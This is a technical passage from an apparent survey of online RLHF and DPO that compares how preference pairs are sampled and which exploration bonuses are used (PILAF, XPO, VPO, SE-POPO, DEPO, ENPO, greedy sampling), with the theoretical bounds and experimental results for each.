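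They tried this simpler version on a three-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model as both the simulated labeller and the final judge. The hybrid run began with 25,000 offline pairs and added 52,000 new labels over three rounds, while offline DPO used 77,000 offline pairs, the same total. The hybrid run reached an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO, and won 67% of comparisons with it. But another method reached 2.59 with no new labels from the simulated labeller, by fitting a reward model to the offline pairs and using it to label responses generated in several stages. No run drew both responses from the current policy, so the experiment is evidence for collecting new labels but provides little evidence on whether the two responses should come from different sources.

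Commercial developers were pairing variants of their models before this theory existed. According to Xiong and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared versions of the policy from different points in training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used both model variants and different sampling temperatures. Xiong and colleagues treat both practices as rough approximations of the enhancer, since they make the two sources differ while keeping them fairly close. Dong and colleagues drew half of their candidates at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, then picked the best and the worst. Ye and colleagues dropped the Bradley–Terry assumption but kept the main agent and the enhancer, and made the enhancer the main agent's adversary.

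### How the sampler affects the speed of learning

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) examines whether the source of the two responses would still matter if labels were unlimited. The analysis simplifies almost everything except the sampler. The policy chooses from a fixed list of responses and has a separate parameter for each. Labels are unlimited, so every update uses the exact gradient of the DPO loss. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

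Writing $\hat r$ for DPO's implicit reward, the error on a pair is

$$\delta(y_1,y_2)=\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big]$$

This is the true reward difference minus the difference the policy has learned. Once it is zero for every pair, the policy is optimal under the KL penalty.

The *uniform* sampler draws both responses uniformly at random from the whole list. The *mixed* sampler combines these uniform pairs with tilted pairs, in which the first response is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$ and the second with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat r}$. A tilted pair tends to contain one response that the policy has learned to favour and one it has learned to avoid. Shi and colleagues also analyse a version that tilts by the true rewards. It is slightly faster but can't be used in practice because the true rewards are unknown.

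After $T$ updates, the error is at most $0.588^T$ with the uniform sampler and at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the mixed one. The uniform sampler converges *linearly*, meaning each update multiplies the bound by a constant, while the mixed sampler converges *quadratically*, meaning each new bound is a constant times the square of the previous one.

| Updates | Largest possible error, uniform sampler | Largest possible error, mixed sampler |
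|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 |

The uniform sampler's bound takes 29 updates to fall as low as the mixed sampler's bound does in five. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, in which the uniform sampler can't converge faster than linearly, so the difference isn't only due to a loose proof.

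The reason lies in the shape of the logistic function. An update corrects a pair in proportion to the difference between its true and predicted preference probabilities, which is roughly $\sigma'(g)\,\delta$, where $g$ is the reward gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.20 at a gap of 1. DPO therefore corrects the same error about a fifth more slowly on the wider pair, and no single learning rate suits both. The remedy comes from an identity:

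$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(g)}=2+e^{g}+e^{-g}$$

The 2 comes from the uniform pairs, and the exponentials come from the tilted pairs. Together they draw a pair with a gap of 1 about 27% more often than a pair with no gap, which offsets the slower correction of pairs with a gap. A single learning rate can then remove the first-order error on every pair, leaving only a remainder that depends on the square of the error.

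Real labels are noisy, and with noisy gradients the convergence is no longer quadratic. Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed sampler, with an extra step that discards some extreme pairs, still reduces the typical error to at most 14 times the noise level. Their proof requires the noise to be below 1/576, which is very low for a gradient estimated from yes-or-no labels. They don't prove that the uniform sampler does worse under noise, and leave that question open.

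The analysis also assumes that every sampler eventually leads to the same policy. This is true under Bradley–Terry, because a single set of rewards fits all the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one solution for each combination of sampler and reference policy, provided both give every response some probability. But if preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, different samplers can have different solutions, so the choice of sampler can affect which model the developer gets as well as how soon. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. A sampler that draws all three equally often gives them equal implicit rewards. A sampler that draws almost nothing but A and B makes A's implicit reward about 0.85 higher than B's.

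For a language model, responses drawn uniformly would be mostly gibberish, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the current policy $\pi$. In some pairs, they draw both responses from $\pi$. In the others, they draw one response from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. On this reading, ordinary on-policy sampling corresponds to the slow uniform sampler, and pairing the current policy with the reference policy corresponds to the tilted half of the mixed sampler.

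The experiment compared four samplers on two sets of prompts over three rounds, with three random seeds for each. The figures below are win rates against the reference policy on held-out prompts.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
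| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.4 points is over sampling both responses from the reference policy. Over ordinary on-policy sampling, the mixed sampler gains 2.4 points on the first set and 0.9 on the second, where its standard deviation is 1.7. After two rounds, the gains were smaller (0.9 and 0.2 points), although a method that learns faster should show its advantage early. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the results. Its labels were exact preference probabilities, so the training had none of the noise of single human choices.

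### Tilting the policy one token at a time

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) arrives at nearly the same sampler from a different starting point. DPO makes the policy better at predicting labels, while the developer wants a policy with a high value of $J$, the objective that combines true reward with the KL penalty. The two aims agree in the end, but during training the step that most improves the predictions may not be the step that most improves $J$. Feng and colleagues looked for a way to sample pairs that would make these steps point in the same direction.

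PILAF tosses a coin for each prompt. On heads, it draws both responses from the current policy as usual. On tails, it draws one response from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$, which give each possible next token $t$ the probabilities

$$\pi^{+}(t)\propto\pi(t)\left(\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi^{-}(t)\propto\pi(t)\left(\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

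All of these depend on the prompt and the text so far. $\pi^+$ *extrapolates* by taking the changes that training has made to the reference policy a little further, while $\pi^-$ *interpolates* by undoing some of them. The $\beta$ here is the same as in the KL penalty, so there is no new setting to tune.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has raised the probability of the first from 30% to 60%. At $\beta=0.1$, $\pi^+$ gives it 63% and $\pi^-$ gives it 57%. The two responses choose different tokens about 48% of the time, with or without this difference in probabilities. But when they differ, the $\pi^+$ response is now a little more likely to have the token that training has made more likely. Over hundreds of tokens, these small differences add up, and the label becomes a test of whether the changes so far were improvements. The practical sampler of Shi and colleagues uses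 an exponent of one half in place of $\beta$, which moves the probabilities in this example much further apart, to 74% and 45%.

When training begins, the current policy and the reference policy are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling and can only help once the current policy differs from the reference.

Feng and colleagues call the method optimal in two senses. The first is that, with their sampler, the gradient of the DPO loss points in the same direction as the gradient of $J$, apart from an error that depends on the square of the remaining mistakes in the rewards. This result also relies on the identity for $1/\sigma'$.

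The other sense is statistical and rests on a formula for the information in a comparison. For any sampler, this information is the product of the label's variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins, and a matrix that grows with the difference between the responses' gradients. The variance is 0.25 for two equally good responses and about 0.045 for a reward gap of 3. Ideally, then, the responses would be close in quality and different in nearly every other way. PILAF draws pairs with a wide reward gap slightly more often, just enough to make up for how little information each provides, rather than seeking out the ideal pairs. As a result, the rewards are most accurate in the directions where errors would reduce $J$ most, and the shortfall in $J$ shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is now the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of labels.

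This is a weaker claim than the word *optimal* suggests, because neither theorem shows that every other sampler needs more labels. Both theorems assume Bradley–Terry, and the statistical one also assumes that the model can represent the true reward exactly and that labels are plentiful. The theorems also describe an idealised sampler that requires sums over all possible responses. The working version sets those sums to 1, which is reasonable when $\beta$ is small, and treats each token separately.

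Feng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at $\beta=0.1$, using a reward model to simulate the labeller. In the iterative setting, they compared the samplers over the second round of training. In the online setting, the policy received new labels at every step.

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
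| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| Current and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and the highest value of $J$. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, which Feng and colleagues also count as a reduction in labeling. In the online setting, ordinary sampling got almost the same reward but moved the policy much further from the reference policy. When training started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset, PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence than ordinary sampling.

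Pairing the current policy directly with the reference policy beat ordinary sampling on $J$ in the iterative setting but did clearly worse in the online one. The training loss may partly explain these results, since this baseline also included the exploration term of Xie and colleagues. The formula for information suggests another reason. As the policy improves, it beats the reference policy more predictably, so the labels provide little information.

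PILAF needs the same number of labels per pair as ordinary sampling but more computation. Generating a response from $\pi^+$ or $\pi^-$ requires running both the current and the reference model at every token. A tilted pair therefore takes four model runs instead of the usual two, and the average is three, or 50% more. With human labellers, the extra computation matters little if PILAF really does reduce the number of labels needed. The evidence that it does comes from one model and one dataset, and the same reward model both labelled the training pairs and graded the resulting policies. Feng and colleagues suggest testing larger models and human labels next.

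### Responses from other models

The samplers of Shi and Feng stay close to the current policy. A developer could move much further from it by using responses from a stronger model, or from an offline dataset that other models wrote. Such responses are plentiful, differ from the policy's own, and are often better.

The policy may learn little from a pair it would never produce. Suppose a stronger model writes an excellent response that the policy would generate once in a billion samples. Doubling that probability lowers the DPO loss by exactly as much as doubling the probability of a response that the policy writes one time in ten, but users would notice only the second change. Even models from the same family can differ by far more than this, judging by the KL divergence that Ye and colleagues measured between two Gemma models. When Tang and colleagues trained a policy offline on pairs from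 much stronger policies, it barely improved.

One reply is that what a reward model learns from one response carries over to others. Xiong and colleagues point out that, in their theorems, the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the reward is, not how complicated the policy is. Judging whether a text is polite is far simpler than writing a polite text, and even small models do it well. A reward model could therefore learn the value of politeness from responses from any source and apply it to the policy's own. This argument is convincing for general qualities, but less so for mistakes peculiar to the policy, which other models' responses won't contain.

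*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that training can succeed even when the preferred response is weak, as long as it is better than the one it is paired with. This contradicts the common assumption that the preferred response must be better than what the policy can already write. The paper also cites earlier work in which both responses were wrong but one was less wrong. If so, the contrast within a pair can matter more than the quality of either response, and developers don't need responses from the strongest model available. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives quality more weight. In its simplified model of training, frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and speed up learning. That doesn't help much in the billion-to-one case, where the response is excellent but the policy never writes it.

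The answer may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the pairs. It reports confirming its hypothesis that on-policy pairs help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. This fits the small gap that Tang and colleagues found on chat, but it fits less well with their clear gaps on summarisation and helpfulness, neither of which has a single right answer.

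Some methods combine offline and online data. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) keeps an offline dataset throughout training and adds new pairs, each with one response from the current policy and one from a second policy updated alongside it. The aim is to reach a near-optimal policy with fewer samples than either kind of data would need alone. Feng and colleagues describe a design that ranks one new response from the current policy together with two stored responses from the reference policy.

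The case for reusing old pairs is strong, because someone has already paid for the labels. Collecting new labels for another model's responses is harder to justify. Even Xiong and colleagues' enhancer, which is designed to differ from the main agent, has to stay within a KL limit of it. A model hundreds of units of KL away would satisfy that limit only if the labels so far had left an enormous amount unknown.

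## Rewarding the model for exploring

Responses from other models add variety, but the policy learns little from labels on text it would never write. Developers can instead change what the policy itself writes by adding an *exploration bonus* to the training objective. This term pushes the policy towards responses whose quality is still uncertain given the existing labels. These responses then appear among the next candidates, so labellers can judge how good they are.

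### When the better response is rare

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference policy writes B once in a million samples. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of B by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so it writes B 99.8% of the time. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and will almost certainly not draw B in 20,000 queries. Every query then compares A with itself, which provides no training signal, so the policy stays 0.31 below the best possible value of $J$, the reward minus the KL penalty.

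Xie and colleagues call this kind of sampling *passive exploration* and prove that it can fail for a very long time. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a two-response problem in which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best $J$ for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ queries. That is about 134,000 queries at $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$. Iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way. Labelling fresh responses doesn't help because they are all A.

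The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means acting on the most favourable assumption that fits the data so far. In the example, labels on A alone are consistent with any reward for B. If the developer knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most favourable assumption is that B is better by 1, and a policy trained on that assumption writes B almost every time. If B is better, the policy is already close to the best one. If B is worse, labellers will reject it in most comparisons with A, and a few dozen labels will correct the estimate.

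### Adding optimism to the DPO loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, gets its bonus from the formula behind DPO. Writing $V(x)$ for $\beta\log Z(x)$, the formula becomes

$$V(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$V(x)$ is the highest value of $J$ that any policy can reach on the prompt, and the equation holds for every response $y$. Xie and colleagues put other policies in place of $\pi^*$ and treat the result as an estimate of the value each policy implies. Optimism then means choosing, among policies that fit the labels about equally well, one with a high implied value. For a given response, neither the true reward nor the reference probability depends on the policy being trained, so the implied value goes up when $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ goes down. The loss is therefore

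$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

where the DPO loss is a sum over all the labelled pairs, $\tilde y_i$ is a response drawn from the reference policy for prompt $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. In code, this adds one line to online DPO. XPO also changes the sampler, because each query now pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can make the method fail at small $\beta$, even when the reference policy covers the good responses well.

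The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to write. Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses gain what these lose. The DPO loss penalises any change that contradicts a label, so the probability moves most easily to unlabelled responses. In the earlier example with labels on A and B only, plain DPO could not distinguish a policy that almost never writes C from one that writes it 97% of the time. The XPO loss is lower for the policy that usually writes C, by about $3.5\alpha$ for each reference response in the sum. Song and colleagues treated the freedom to move probability to unlabelled responses as a fault in offline DPO. It is useful in XPO because the next queries will include C, and their labels will show whether C should keep its new probability. The risk is that the term favours unlabelled responses regardless of quality, so it raises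 the probability of nonsense as readily as that of a promising new answer until somebody labels them.

XPO comes with a guarantee. After $T$ queries, and apart from constants and logarithms, the best of its policies falls short of the best possible $J$ by at most

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the *coverability*, which resembles the coverage ratio in Song and colleagues' analysis but replaces the reference policy with the best data distribution anyone could choose:

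$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

In the two-response example, drawing A and B equally often gives a coverability of at most 2, whereas coverage by the reference policy can be as bad as a million. So the number of labels XPO needs doesn't depend on how rarely the reference policy produces the better response.

The guarantee depends on coverability, which is hard to know for a language model. Coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses if the policies are free to differ in every way, and it is small only if they are closely related. The guarantee also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and exact minimisation of the loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, so training can get stuck. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, and exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small.

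Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the prompts and simulated labeller of Dong and colleagues. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by a language model. The same pipeline without the exploration bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9, though it was slightly ahead of XPO on both benchmarks after one round. On school mathematics, the run without the bonus ended at 72.9%, slightly below the starting model's 73.5%, while XPO reached 76.0%. These are single runs, and Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can move the chat win rates by three or four points, more than the gain from the bonus.

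### What other bonuses reward

Cen and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar bonus at almost the same time in value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), as did Shenao Zhang and colleagues (2024) in self-exploring language models (SELM). In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) write all three methods in the same form. Each method fits a reward model to the labels, but adds to the fitting objective $\alpha$ times the highest $J$ that any policy could reach if that reward model were correct. The reward model therefore overestimates responses whose rewards are uncertain, and the policy trained on it tries those responses.

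Labels determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would make the bonus larger without contradicting any label. VPO prevents this by measuring rewards relative to the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy*. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, interpret XPO and SELM as using the reference policy as the calibration policy.

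*Count-based* bonuses reward novelty directly. In a problem with a few choices, the bonus for a choice is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. Almost every response from a language model is new, so counting whole responses is pointless. A developer can instead count features, using the same uncertainty $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$ that Xiong and colleagues used for their enhancer. This uncertainty also shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of labeled pairs with similar features.

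| Bonus | What it rewards | Source of the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Moving probability away from the reference policy's usual responses | Current policy and reference policy |
| SELM | Reward estimates under which some policy would far outscore the reference policy | Current policy and reference policy |
| VPO | Reward estimates under which some policy would far outscore a calibration policy | Both from the current policy |
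| Count-based | Responses or features that few labels cover | Depends on the method |

### Optimistic policies that ask uninformative questions

The weakest part of XPO's guarantee is the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the number of queries needed contains the factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 163,000 for a range of 3. Xie and colleagues considered this exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues instead trace it to how the pairs are chosen. When one response is far better than the other, the logistic function is almost flat, so even a large error in the reward hardly changes the predicted label.

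At a reward gap of 10, for example, an error of 0.0001 in the predicted preference corresponds to an error of about 2 in the reward. Gaps this wide are realistic, for example on a question with a single correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that drawing one response from a weak policy, such as the reference policy, is a poor way to choose pairs, because the current policy's response wins nearly every time, even when it is far from the best.

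Li and Yan turn this concern into a proof using three responses. In the following version, their rewards are 0, 8 and 10. The reference policy almost always generates the worst response, and generates each of the other two once in 10,000 samples. An optimistic policy soon stops generating the worst response, but each query still compares one of the good responses with a response from the reference policy, which is nearly always the worst one. In 10,000 such comparisons, the response with reward 10 would lose about 0.5 times on average and the response with reward 8 about 3 times, so the labels hardly distinguish them. Comparing the two good responses directly would quickly show which is better, since the one with reward 10 would win 88% of the time.

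Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best $J$ throughout the first 10,000 queries. These numbers are small because they have to hold for every $\beta$ up to 1. In the failure they describe, the policy splits its probability equally between the two good responses, which at $\beta=0.1$ puts it about 0.93 below the best $J$ on every query. The result doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee, because at a reward range of 10 that guarantee requires an impractically large number of queries.

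Drawing both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, leads to a different failure. Suppose one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0, the reference policy writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly writes the best one. With probability 4/9, the first query doesn't include the best response, so the label gives no information about its reward. The bonus favours reward estimates under which the policy would beat the calibration policy by as much as possible, so the best response can get the lowest possible estimated reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the new policy then writes that response about once in 22,000 samples. Later queries keep comparing the two bad responses with each other, although the large uncertainty is about how each of them compares with the best.

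Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO stays half a point or more below the best $J$ for about 11,000 rounds in this example. At $\beta=0.05$, the figure is about 243 million. Regret grows linearly over these rounds, so the average loss per query doesn't shrink. The optimistic policy does generate responses whose rewards are uncertain, but the comparisons it selects don't reduce that uncertainty.

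They fix this by updating the calibration policy each round. The bonus measures rewards relative to the current policy, and the query compares a response from the current policy with one from the policy before it. The new policy favours responses that may be better than the old policy's, and the label tests whether they are. The comparisons remain close as the policies improve. This is much like the existing practice of pairing two recent snapshots, but it adds a reason for choosing neighbouring ones.

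With this change, regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $T^{0.67}$ at $\beta=1$, and the bound has no terms exponential in the reward range or in $1/\beta$. The usual rate is $T^{0.5}$, and Li and Yan conjecture that regret must grow faster than this if the exponential terms are removed. But their theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the bound grows at least with the square of the length of that list. A language model can write so many different responses that the bound is vacuous. The diagnosis of which comparisons waste labels still carries over to language models.

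Chen and colleagues arrived at a similar repair for their own method, SE-POPO. It keeps one policy as the opponent for a fixed number of rounds and then replaces it with the improved policy. Within each interval, queries compare the current policy's response with the opponent's, and the bonus rewards the predicted chance of beating the opponent:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{opp}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big]$$

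where $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{opp}}$ is the opponent. A win probability can't exceed 1, so the bonus gains almost nothing from pushing an already high reward estimate still higher.

Replacing the opponent matters because win rates are informative only against an opponent of similar strength. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds that of the opponent's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward against the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. An accurate estimate of win rates then gives a fairly accurate estimate of rewards, and the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with the reward range. If the policy's lead over the opponent grows beyond 1, the bound no longer applies until the opponent is next replaced.

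### Bonuses based on past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines the win-rate bonus of Chen and colleagues with a count of features. Its method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of the model's internal activations while writing it, compressed to 512 numbers. The difference between two responses' representations is $z$ in the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$, and DEPO adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap inside $\sigma$. This is meant to keep the policy from abandoning a whole region of responses after a few unfavorable labels.

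To save computation, the working version applies the bonus only to responses in pairs that already have labels. Each pair's uncertainty is then a constant inside the logistic function and affects training by changing the slope. It strengthens the upward push on a response only if training has already cut that response's probability substantially, and otherwise weakens it. This fits the aim of reconsidering discarded responses, but it is a much narrower form of exploration than seeking out whatever is most uncertain.

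The theory behind DEPO does not improve the rate at which regret grows. It replaces a term that grows as $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of features, with one that grows as $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how well the comparisons cover the least covered direction. The theorem assumes that every difference vector has a length of at most 1, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$, which it reaches when the vectors are spread evenly over all $d$ directions. At that value the two rates are equal, and for any smaller $\gamma$ the new one is worse. Both terms also contain a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights, the kind of factor that SE-POPO was designed to remove.

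The experiments are more encouraging. Each method was used to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with the same simulated labeller. The table gives the results after the last round. POPO is the part of SE-POPO that runs within one interval.

| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Medium programming problems solved |
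|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 | 15.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 | 18.8% |

The model that supplied the training labels also judged the responses for the two win rates. The programming column comes from a separate experiment with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, in which the program that passed more tests won the comparison.

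Most of the improvement in both columns comes from plain online DPO, since the starting models scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.8% on the medium programming problems. The bonuses add 0.4 to 1.6 points to the win rates, with error margins of around half a point, and about 2 to 5 points on AlpacaEval 2. On the medium programming problems, DEPO gains 4.3 points over online DPO, but XPO and POPO gain less than one. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, against 57.6% for online DPO, but on hard ones the difference was only one point. Chen and colleagues claim large margins for SE-POPO over earlier methods, but in this comparison POPO and XPO are close.

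The strength of the bonus, $\alpha$, also needs tuning. The win rate on training-like prompts was 72.2% with $\alpha$ at a tenth of the chosen value and 72.4% with $\alpha$ at twice that value, both slightly below online DPO without a bonus. A developer who has to buy several sets of labels to find the right $\alpha$ could easily spend more than the bonus saves.

Another test supports the objection to pairing with the reference policy. On general prompts, DEPO ended with an average reward of 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference policy. Feng and colleagues had also found that pairing with the reference policy worked badly in their online setting.

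### Exploration without a reward

All of these bonuses rest on the assumption that some reward explains the labels. When preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no such reward exists and "the best response" has no clear meaning. *Nash learning* treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trained to win comparisons against the other, subject to a KL penalty. The goal is the equilibrium policy, which does at least as well as any opponent after both penalties are included.

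In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that INPO, the usual iterative method for this game, has the same problem as online DPO. They construct a game in which INPO doesn't explore enough unless the number of queries grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, even though it draws its responses from a policy that changes every round. By their formula, at $\beta=0.02$ INPO has at least an even chance of making no real progress in roughly the first 33,000 queries.

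Their remedy, ENPO, adds an *explorer policy*. In each round, the algorithm looks for an opponent that would expose parts of the game that past comparisons cover poorly, then compares this explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. The main policy's loss also gets an extra term, but it has the opposite effect to XPO's, raising the probability of the policy's own recent responses. This keeps the main policy stable while the explorer tries riskier responses, a split similar to the one between the main agent and the enhancer.

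Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ without fitting a separate preference model. In tests on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model, a simplified version consistently beat the other RLHF and Nash methods using the same amount of computation. The simplified version replaces the search for an opponent with a substitute that takes less computation, so the tests support the general idea more than the theorem.

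### The case for adding no bonus

Other theorists argue that the KL penalty already makes the policy explore. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies greedy sampling, in which the policy acts on the current best estimate of rewards or preferences without an exploration bonus. It proves that this is efficient under the Bradley–Terry model and under general preferences, with online or offline data. Avoiding the bonus is appealing in practice because theoretical bonuses are often difficult to compute for a language model. The paper treats a whole response as a single choice, as most theory of RLHF does.

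The word *greedy* is slightly misleading here. A greedy algorithm without a KL penalty would always choose the response with the highest estimated reward, and one bad early estimate could rule out the best response for ever. With the penalty, the policy never drops a response completely. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the policy that maximises $J$ satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \ge\ e^{-R/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

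With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, however low its current estimated reward is. Labellers will therefore still see it occasionally and can correct the estimate.

Small errors in the estimated rewards also reduce $J$ less under the penalty. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, but their estimated rewards differ by $\delta$. The policy gives slightly more probability to the response with the higher estimate, and the loss in $J$ is about $\delta^2/(8\beta)$. Errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, so the loss per query shrinks as $1/n$ and adds up to about $\log T$ over $T$ queries. Without a penalty, the loss per query can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$, which adds up to about $2\sqrt T$. For 10,000 queries, the two sums are roughly 10 and 200.

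Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, use this argument to analyse greedy and optimistic methods together. Their measure is the total shortfall in $J$, so the policy competes with the best policy under the penalty and not with the single best response. Let $D$ stand for the difficulty of learning the reward, which is about $d^2$ for a reward that is linear in $d$ features. Apart from logarithms, the limits on regret are

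$$\text{greedy: }\ \frac{D}{\beta}\,e^{R/\beta}\qquad\qquad\text{optimistic: }\ \min\Big\{\frac{D}{\beta},\ \sqrt{DT}\Big\}$$

The limit for optimistic methods also applies, on average, to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward at random and acts on it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has the same kind of exponential constant in its bounds and does not settle whether that constant is necessary. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factors that multiply $D$ are as follows.

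| $\beta$ | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 220,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 billion | 20 |

The dispute between the two camps is mostly about the strength of the penalty. In the two-response example at $\beta=1$, even the best policy generates B only 2.7 times in a million, and a policy that never discovers B loses less than one millionth of a point. Rare responses are therefore not worth finding when the penalty is strong. At $\beta=0.05$, failing to discover B loses 0.31 points, and the guarantee for greedy sampling is useless.

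The table gives upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that greedy sampling is billions of times worse. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh give no matching lower bound. But Xie and colleagues construct a case where passive sampling needs a number of queries exponential in $1/\beta$, though with a much smaller exponent, so better proofs can't remove the exponential altogether.

The table also makes optimism look better than it is in RLHF, because Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh assume that the algorithm observes a noisy reward for each response. In RLHF, it observes only which of two responses won. This difference causes the failures that Li and Yan found. An optimistic algorithm always learns something about an uncertain response when it observes the reward, but it may learn almost nothing when it compares the response with a poorly chosen alternative.

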